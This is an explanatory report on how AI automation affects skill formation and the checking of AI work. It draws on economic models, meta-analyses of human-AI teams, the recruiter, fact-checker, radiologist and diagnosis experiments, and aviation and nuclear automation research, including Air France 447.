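In Catalini and colleagues' model, automation always reduces hands-on experience because AI never creates new work for junior staff. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) allows AI both to reduce experience and to create new junior work, and finds that cheaper AI can raise or lower future skill.

In their model, people start as workers, learn from the tasks they do and become managers once they are skilled enough. Managers use their skill, with help from AI, to create new tasks, such as new product lines. A worker's skill grows at the rate

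learning speed × (all tasks − automated tasks).

Cheaper AI takes away existing tasks, but it also helps managers create new ones, so the range of tasks left to workers can shrink or grow.

If the economy has a large capacity for learning, either of two opposite outcomes can sustain itself. When workers learn fast, they put off becoming managers, because staying on makes them more skilled. Skilled workers are then plentiful and their labour is cheap, so firms automate less and leave workers more tasks to learn from. When workers learn slowly, they become managers almost at once. The few workers who remain are expensive, so firms automate more and leave them few tasks to learn from.

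The table uses a simplified version of the model in which only managers' skill creates new tasks. The settings are invented. Each year, beginners replace the 5% of people who leave the workforce.

| Price of AI (model's index) | Yearly skill growth, slow-learning outcome | Yearly skill growth, fast-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.37 | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 4.2% |

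The same fall in price speeds up learning in one economy and ends it in the other. Afrouzi and colleagues call the slow-learning outcome a human-capital trap. Output is lower there and new workers can expect to be worse off over their lives, but in their numerical example firms earn nearly the same profits in both outcomes. No firm has much reason to change course alone, because skills are useful throughout the industry and workers trained on the junior tasks it kept could leave to become managers at its competitors.

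If workers can learn only a little on the job and tasks get steeply harder to automate, there is only one outcome at each price of AI. As AI gets cheaper, learning then falls gradually until it stops at full automation. In this model, an economy adapts to automation only if its workers can learn a lot on the job and it is already in the fast-learning outcome. Afrouzi and colleagues compare steady states, so they can't say which outcome a real economy will reach or how long it would take. They also chose the model's settings rather than estimating them from data.

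In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, automated tasks always succeed, so nobody has to check them. Lost skill means fewer new products for the economy, but it causes no accidents. In reality, new tasks might preserve training for junior workers and still leave experts with more work than they can check.

The two models also call for different policies. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automated tasks and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging new tasks as well. Catalini and colleagues favor liability rules, which aim to make firms check their AI's work. Neither the tax nor the subsidy would do that.

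### Simulated practice and liability

If juniors no longer learn from real work, they might learn from simulations. In the earlier example of the missing junior loop, keeping experience at its original level would require spending 45% of working time on simulated practice, which is all the time the AI saved on hands-on work. Some of that time would remain saved only if practice taught faster than the work it replaces. If an hour of practice taught three times as much as an hour of real work, 15% of working time would be enough.

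MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) presents Catalini's argument that AI practice could compress years of experience into months. This can't happen in the detailed version of the model, where an hour of simulated practice is worth no more than an hour of real work. Catalini and colleagues also argue that simulation can't take people beyond what AI can do, since AI could automate any task that people can simulate perfectly. But a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A flight simulator can teach a pilot to handle an engine failure without reproducing everything that happens in the air. Finding someone to pay for practice may be the harder problem, because a trained employee can leave for a competitor.

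Strong liability would give firms a reason to spend more on checking, but they might still be unable to check effectively, because liability can't quickly produce experts or slow a fast system enough for them to follow. Knight Capital bore its trading loss itself, yet its staff failed to recognise the warnings in time.

According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that society can simply restrict AI to helping people, because he thinks competition would make such limits hard to sustain. He and his colleagues also recommend cryptographic records of which people and AI systems produced a piece of work. Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and co-created the digital currency project Diem, so this remedy comes from his own field. Such records could help establish who is liable, but even a reliable record doesn't make the work correct.

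### Predictions and current data

One prediction is that the amount of AI work per supervisor will outgrow the time available to check it. This may already be happening at OpenAI. In an article about a letter that the UK AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that each OpenAI researcher now directs, on average, AI agents that do nearly six working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Even a researcher who did nothing but check could spend only about ten minutes on each hour's worth of work. That may be enough for code that automatic tests can cover, but probably not for a judgement about which experiment to run next. The institute warned that if AI output outgrows human checking, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. In December it reported that the most advanced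 models are becoming harder to oversee.

OpenAI is an extreme case, and the figure measures how much work was done, not how much went unchecked. A better test would measure each year what share of AI output people check, how long they take and how many planted errors they find. If the theory is right, the cost of catching each error should rise as experienced staff retire, and checking should decline most where firms pay least for mistakes. A change in liability law that affected only some firms would be a good way to test the second prediction.

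Both models predict that AI can reduce entry-level work, and US data fit this prediction. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists. In August 2026 the same researchers estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But fewer junior jobs today may not lead to a shortage of experts later, because firms may need fewer experts or the remaining juniors may learn more from each year of work.

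Some direct evidence also indicates that using AI can slow learning. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI gained less skill than those who weren't. Studies have also measured some skill loss among doctors, but a decline in a whole profession's expertise would take many years to show up.

Pay and promotions could help show whether an economy is in Afrouzi and colleagues' trap. In the slow-learning outcome, junior workers are scarce and well paid for their level of skill, and they become managers early, with little experience. In the fast-learning outcome, they earn less at first, stay in junior jobs longer and become much better managers. Fewer junior jobs, rising junior pay and early promotion would therefore together be a sign of the trap. If junior pay falls and young people can't find work, neither outcome fits, because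 everyone in the model has a job.

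## Experiments comparing human-AI teams with each alone

Researchers can test whether a human-AI team does better than its members by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people with the AI. Most experiments leave out the AI alone. In those that include it, people with generative AI do worse on average than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, even though people usually do better with AI than without it.

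### Why a study needs three arms

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how leaving out an arm (a group that works under one arrangement) can hide findings. Participants from the same pool did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
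| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI assistance improved people's performance by 14 points for hotel reviews and 9 for birds, but only the bird task showed complementarity, because people judging reviews would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave. From the two human arms alone, a reader would conclude that AI assistance is more useful for hotel reviews.

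A study needs a human-only arm to detect whether working with AI makes people perform worse. If it leaves out the team arm, it can show whether people or the AI perform better alone, but not what they could achieve together. For example, separate scores of 73% and 81% would not be enough to predict that the pair would reach 90%.

A study that tests people alone, AI alone and the two together compares the team only with the AI it is using. To compare the team with a later AI, researchers also need to test a more capable system alone, which few do. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these studies also can't cover jobs that people or AI can't do at all without the other. Those may be some of the jobs where teams are most useful.

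### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers expressed differences between average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

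*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
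| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Likely range for that comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Experiments that tested AI alone | 106 | 54 |

The shortfall therefore appears with language models as well as with older prediction software. It may not have grown, since the ranges overlap and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 when eight unusual experiments are excluded. Only 54 of the 451 generative-AI experiments tested the AI alone, so nearly nine in ten can't show whether the human-AI team did better than the AI would have by itself. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the systems it covers are probably well behind today's.

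These averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the team beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The overall average therefore depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run. The average of −0.23 is roughly what one would get if the AI was better in seven results out of ten. If people had been better in seven out of ten, the average would have been about +0.16, in favor of teams.

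Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. When that person was less accurate than the AI, overruling it was more likely to introduce an error than correct one. If this pattern holds as AI improves at a given task, teams will do best early on, and AI alone will overtake them some time after it becomes better than people alone.

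The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. Teams fell short by 0.27 when they chose among set options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. In the 2026 studies, AI alone was clearly better than people at decisions and about as good as them at creative tasks.

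Two features of the method may make teams look slightly worse than they are. If a person and an AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score has probably been lucky, so the team is compared with a score that is a little too high. The 2026 analysis also counts speed as performance. An AI working alone is nearly always faster than a person using it, so a team could be more accurate than the AI and still score worse on speed.

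The estimated gain over people alone may be too high for another reason. Small experiments reported bigger gains than large ones, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A statistical check for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't settle whether any are missing.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested whether people take less care when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct.

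Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time, or no AI at all. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight more with their assigned AI, if any, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and made better decisions. But the difference in accuracy is statistically significant only when each decision is weighted by how confident the recruiter felt. On the plain share of right decisions, it is about one point. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these shares from the paper's results:

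| Arrangement | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 72.3% |
| Recruiters with the 75% AI | 75.4% |
| Recruiters with the 85% AI | 74.4% |
| The 75% AI alone | 75% |
| The 85% AI alone | 85% |

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the advantage of the weaker AI "clear and striking", which is too strong for a one-point gap. The gap between the 85%-accurate AI alone and the recruiters who used it is more striking. Over 32 decisions, that AI would get about 27 right, while a recruiter using it got about 24. Because each decision was yes or no, disagreeing with the AI either fixed a mistake or created one. On average, recruiters created over three more mistakes than they fixed.

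These recruiters may have paid less attention, but they would have done better if they had paid none and accepted every recommendation. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

If the 85% AI stands in for a later and better system, the experiment compares human-AI teams with full automation both now and later. Recruiters using the 75% AI did about as well as that AI alone and ten points worse than the 85% AI alone. Giving recruiters the 85% AI instead did not improve results when they kept the final say.

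Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter can either investigate an application, which takes effort but reveals the right answer, or rely on the AI. The recruiter investigates only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. Suppose that half of the applicants are suitable and that the recruiter values avoiding the effort a fifth as much as making a right decision. In the model, the recruiter then investigates 60% of applications with an AI that is 75% accurate, but only 32% with one that is 85% accurate. About 4% of final decisions are wrong in both cases. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they investigate every application, and only 1.2% of decisions are wrong with an AI that is 97% accurate.

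Errors in this model rise and then fall as the AI improves, much like the errors missed by a supervisor whose attention fades. But in the model, effort always leads to the right answer, so the team always does at least as well as the AI alone. Real recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time. When a person's best effort is less accurate than the AI, losing some of that effort does little harm.

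The advantage of the weaker AI came almost entirely from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to disagree with it. But these recruiters did worse than beginners when they used the 85% accurate AI or the perfect one. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was always right sometimes overruled it.

It is unclear whether another experiment would find the same advantage for the weaker AI. Collins notes that the significant result only just passes the usual threshold. Besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected how carefully people worked. Collins is more confident in the finding that recruiters spent less time when they had the better AI.

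### Fact-checkers and radiologists

People can also lose accuracy by giving a confident AI too little weight, as fact-checkers did in another experiment. Alex Moehring of Purdue University, who co-wrote the study, describes it to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The AI, a classifier rather than a generative system, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When it was very confident, people who could see its estimate were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. Some overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true.

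When a well-calibrated AI is 95% confident that a statement is true, overruling it makes sense only if one's own evidence is very strong. Suppose a fact-checker who is right about such statements 80% of the time thinks this one is false. The AI's odds are 19 to 1 that it is true, and the fact-checker's are 4 to 1 that it is false. If their evidence is independent of the AI's, the combined odds are still 19 to 4 that the statement is true.

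The fact-checker might still overrule the AI. They might be overconfident and believe they are right 97% of the time, which gives odds of about 32 to 1 and outweighs the AI's 19 to 1. Or they might know their own accuracy but treat the AI's 95% as if it were 70%, which gives odds of only 2.3 to 1. Moehring calls this second mistake AI neglect. Both mistakes produce the same wrong answer, but the remedies seem to differ. An overconfident person needs to see their own past errors, while someone who neglects the AI needs to see how often it is right.

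Most of the fact-checkers' lost accuracy came from overconfidence, while the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues lost accuracy almost entirely through AI neglect. Moehring, who also worked on that experiment, thinks radiologists learn through long practice how far to trust their own reading of an X-ray but have no such experience with the AI's.

The radiologists moved their assessments towards the predictions of the AI, which had learned from about 250,000 X-rays. Its confident predictions made them more accurate, but its uncertain ones cancelled out this gain by making them less accurate, partly because they counted evidence from the same X-ray twice.

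A hospital might keep the gains and avoid the losses by showing radiologists only the AI's confident predictions. That would work only if radiologists didn't infer anything from a missing prediction, but a radiologist who knew the rule would soon realise that it meant the AI's confidence was low.

In all three experiments, at least some people would have done better by following the AI more often, contrary to the common worry that people trust AI too much. However, the experiments mostly tested ordinary accuracy, with AI that was better than most of its users. They provide much less evidence about AI that is usually right but sometimes fails in a way that a person could easily see.

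### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that shows how far ahead of individual doctors AI can be, but not how well they would work together. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. Generalist doctors worked through the same kind of simulation with access to reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

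| Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 325 more typical emergency department cases | 46.8% | 80.3% |

Microsoft estimates that the AI also chose tests that cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors chose. A hospital might therefore save money, although nobody has yet measured such a saving in practice.

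The doctors and MAI-DxO worked separately, and the reported comparison has no arm in which doctors used the AI. The study is therefore evidence that MAI-DxO does better on simulated cases than a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show whether adding a doctor to the AI would help or harm.

The figures show how well a doctor would have to judge when to disagree with the AI. If, for illustration, the doctors' errors were independent of the AI's, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of the very hard cases, and only the AI in about 53%. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the AI nine times out of ten, so a doctor who disagreed without a specific reason would usually make the diagnosis worse. But a doctor who could recognise the 6% of cases where only the doctor was right would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, which is worthwhile when mistakes are serious.

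The doctors' arm is also a poor guide to how hospitals handle such cases. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams of doctors usually review them, and the comparison included neither. The gap between the AI and the doctors has already changed with the conditions of the comparison. On the same benchmark a year earlier, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The system's best score was 85.5%, which implies that the doctors scored about 21%. In the 2026 study, the AI's score was about the same, but the doctors scored 36%.

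Most of the AI's ability came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short instruction was right on 78.9% of the hard cases, according to UA.News. The system of coordinated agents added only about four percentage points, though it cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, so a hospital buying today could probably get a better AI.

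Microsoft plans a further study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their ordinary treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it will still compare doctors with AI. To learn whether they should work together, the hospital would also have to let some doctors see the recommendations before deciding.

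### Short trials and rare errors

These experiments measure average accuracy over short periods, usually among people who are new to the tool. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour and had only eight practice cases with their AI. An hour may underestimate teams' long-run accuracy if people need more time to learn when the AI fails, or overestimate it if boredom and skill loss set in later. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 analysis can't show how working with AI affects learning or skills in the long run.

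Severe errors are even harder to study because most experiments are far too small. If no disasters occur in *n* cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Even if MAI-DxO had made no catastrophic mistakes in its 629 simulated cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 210. An experiment would need about 235,000 cases in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between one disaster in 10,000 cases and two.

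A difference that small could still reverse the conclusion. Suppose that AI alone and a team have the accuracy of the 85% AI and the recruiters who used it. In 10,000 decisions, the team then makes 1,060 more errors. If an ordinary error costs $100, those cost $106,000. But if the AI alone would also make one mistake costing $1 million, and people would catch it half the time, they save $500,000 on average. The less accurate arrangement has the lower expected loss. (The costs are invented.)

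Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, make this argument for keeping people involved in high-risk work even where AI is better on average. They propose a scheme for assigning tasks but report no new experiment. They also cite studies in which faulty AI misled clinicians, including specialists, so an error's severity doesn't guarantee that a person will catch it. The argument holds only if people are better at spotting disastrous errors than ordinary ones. That seems plausible for errors that look absurd, such as a tenfold overdose, but much less so for a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist find hard to see.

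### Training and better division of work

Researchers who find that human-AI teams do badly often blame the teams' design. In most experiments, the person and the AI both do the whole task, and then the person decides whose answer to use. TechTarget's *Humans and AI* reports that Vaccaro would prefer to divide the cases between them. In medical imaging, for example, the AI would handle the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a person.

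A hypothetical example shows how this could produce complementarity. An AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 97% of those right. It gets only 60% of the other 300 right, while people get 75% of them right.

| Arrangement | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 859 |
| AI takes the 700 confident cases, people take the other 300 | 904 |

People read less than a third of the cases, and the result is better than with AI alone. This gain requires that the AI's confidence be a good guide to its accuracy and that people do better than the AI on the cases that are hard for it. If people, like the AI, get only 60% of those cases right, dividing the work gains nothing.

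The direct evidence for dividing work is limited but encouraging. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those teams beat the better of the two alone by 0.22 on average, but the likely range was −0.42 to +0.87. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work in some way performed better, relative to the better of the two alone, than teams that didn't (*p* = 0.031). If division made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 3% of the time.

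Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many features and didn't correct for the number of tests. If ten independent features made no difference, there would still be a 27% chance that at least one had a *p*-value that low. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. An experiment that randomly assigned people to divide the work or share every decision would be much better evidence.

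The evidence for training is weaker. Moehring suggests teaching people to combine probabilities but has not tested this. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped online crowdworkers less than other participants, which might mean that skill or motivation helps people use it. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved, but he found that their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the scored task. All of his recruiters had practised with feedback, and those with the 85% AI still did far worse than the AI alone. However, they practised on only eight cases, so they would have seen the AI make only about one mistake.

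Better explanations might help too. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer made no significant difference. In results from 2026, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, perhaps because language models can give explanations in ordinary words. Improving on people alone is a lower standard than complementarity, since people could gain from an explanation and still do worse than the AI.

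Moehring, like Amin and colleagues, suggests training AI to concentrate on what people overlook. A company that chooses AI by its score alone might reject such a system, which is one reason why tests of AI for joint work should include the people who will use it.

Dividing the cases means fully automating some of them, because nobody checks the ones the AI keeps. In the example, the AI gets 21 of its 700 confident cases wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are. For job applications, a firm might reasonably accept them to save its recruiters' time. For medical images, it would want to know how many were missed cancers, and might pay people to check a random sample of the confident cases.

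## Evidence on taking over when automation fails

People who take over a task when automation fails tend to do worse the more the automation had been doing. This finding comes mainly from laboratory experiments with students, and researchers disagree about whether it holds for trained professionals. Even if it does, more automation can lower total risk if it prevents more accidents in normal operation than it adds when it fails.

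### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people might take over badly in industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer controls a process and a person steps in if something goes wrong.

She starts by arguing that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore handles the abnormal cases, which demand more skill than routine ones because something is probably wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work.

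Automation also removes the practice that operators need to handle those cases. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for years may have slipped back to a beginner's level. They then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from faulty equipment or from their last correction. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often.

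An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Watching the automation isn't a reliable way to get it, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

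Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do. The harm may take years to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and she warns that later generations won't have those skills. A good record in the early years of partial automation may therefore predict later performance poorly.

Bainbridge's argument is most convincing where people have to act fast. She accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, and a loan officer who receives a case that an AI couldn't decide may have all afternoon to study it. Her premise that people are left with the hard cases also fits today's AI less well. Engineers train these systems on examples instead of specifying every rule, so a case that the AI can't handle may be easy for a person.

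She suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically. (Knight Capital had no such cut-off.) Where a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending reduces the profit from partial automation.

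### The trade-off in laboratory experiments

Psychologists have tested part of this argument by varying how much of a task they automate and then making the automation fail. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such comparisons. People did better with more automation while it worked and worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

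The meta-analysis ranked the arrangements in each experiment by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
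| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in normal operation is the firmest result. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made people worse at taking over. The average fall in workload could be due to chance. The meta-analysis used rankings that ignored the size of each difference, so it can't show how much worse people became.

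The harm was greatest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure appears to come from only two experiments. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose each action themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when they lose the automation.

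Whether the trade-off makes more automation riskier overall depends on how often it fails:

total risk = (chance it works × risk when it works) + (chance it fails × risk when it fails).

Suppose, with invented figures, that more automation cuts accidents in normal operation from 100 to 40 per million tasks. But when the automation fails, people with less of it have an accident 10% of the time, and people with more have one 30% of the time.

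| How often the automation fails | Accidents per million tasks with less automation | Accidents per million tasks with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 200 | 340 |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 110 | 70 |

More automation is safer here once failures are rarer than about one in 3,300 tasks. Rarer failures may also leave people less prepared, which would change that threshold. But even if people with more automation mishandled every failure, they would still have fewer accidents once failures were rarer than about one in 15,000 tasks.

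All the experiments on breakdowns had a person ready to take over, so they provide no evidence about full automation. They compared degrees of partial automation, and some also tested no automation.

### Professional operators in plant simulators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of professionals doing realistic work was an obvious weakness. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures either by hand or with a computer system set to one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve that should have closed stayed open.

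The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with the failure, and it did not reduce their workload.

In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe another simulator experiment, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. This experiment is weaker evidence about professional crews because most participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated system. The presentation lists six experiments in realistic settings, including these two. None found that more automation made people worse at taking over, but not all of them measured this effect.

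Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment didn't test their claim, because a valve in the plant failed, not the system guiding the crew. More automated guidance might well help people deal with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve also kept the automation from moving to the next step, which partly answers the objection. Their experiment still doesn't show what happens when automation gives wrong advice without any sign of trouble, which is a common way for AI to fail.

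Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured awareness. A questionnaire asked operators which readings had been important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved when the system did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real decline in performance.

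In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which made the test much more sensitive, and still found no effect on the crews' response time or performance. This weakens the objection about the number of crews but not the one about what failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't predict the behaviour of a power station from simple laboratory tasks. If they are right, their own results may not carry over to other complex systems either. A nuclear crew has several trained people and written procedures for many faults, while a doctor or programmer using AI may have neither. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that the evidence on drivers' workload and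 attention is also mixed.

The trade-off therefore seems likely for people with little training and uncertain for professional crews. Good design may also reduce it. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens said that automation failures do less harm if people can see what the automation is doing.

These experiments all predate today's AI, and there seems to be no equivalent yet with AI agents. One could give programmers agents with different degrees of independence, then take the agents away without warning and compare how well the programmers finish the work. In some groups, the agent should start making plausible mistakes instead of being taken away, because people have to notice such a failure before they can take over.

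### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders two years later, and the official French investigation used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes.

The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the sensor tubes. The autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off, and the flight controls went into a backup mode with less protection against dangerous manoeuvres.

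The copilots had to recognise that the airspeed readings were wrong and hold the plane steady without them. Instead, the copilot who was flying raised the nose. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew needed to lower the nose to recover.

| Time after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes control and raises the nose |
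| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds, while the pilot continues to raise the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; within seconds the speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops |
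| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose; the speeds return and so does the stall warning |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The plane hits the sea |

The fault that switched off the autopilot lasted about a minute. The stall warning later became misleading, because it stopped while the plane was still stalled and resumed when the pilot began to respond correctly.

Accounts of the accident differ over how much to blame the crew's preparation and how much the design. Flying's *The Final Chapter* says the investigators connected almost all the events to the crew's training and expectations. In an August 2025 Atlantic essay, the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika emphasize the design. They argue that the autopilot did everything until the pilots' judgement mattered most, then abruptly handed back control amid many confusing warnings. They also cite the historian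 David Mindell's view that the pilots were out of practice.

The official report supports parts of both accounts. It lists the pilots' incorrect control movements and failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but its 41 recommendations cover cockpit design as well as training.

The pilots' records fit Bainbridge's point about lost practice. In the previous six months, the copilot who was flying had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Assuming he flew by hand for five minutes around each, he did so for less than three hours, or under 1% of his flying time. But all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. This training may have been too brief or too different from the real event, since a planned exercise can't reproduce the surprise of a sudden failure at night.

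The handover alone can't explain the crash either. Autor and Manyika describe this kind of instrument failure as fairly routine, so most crews who faced it presumably coped.

Removing the pilots wouldn't have made that plane safer, because its autopilot couldn't fly without airspeed readings. A more capable autopilot might have prevented the crash by holding the nose and engine power steady until the readings returned. The accident therefore suggests that partial automation can be riskier than full automation with a better, later system, but not that it was riskier than letting the plane's existing autopilot fly alone.

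### Aviation's safety record

Flying has become far safer while computers have taken over more of it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39.

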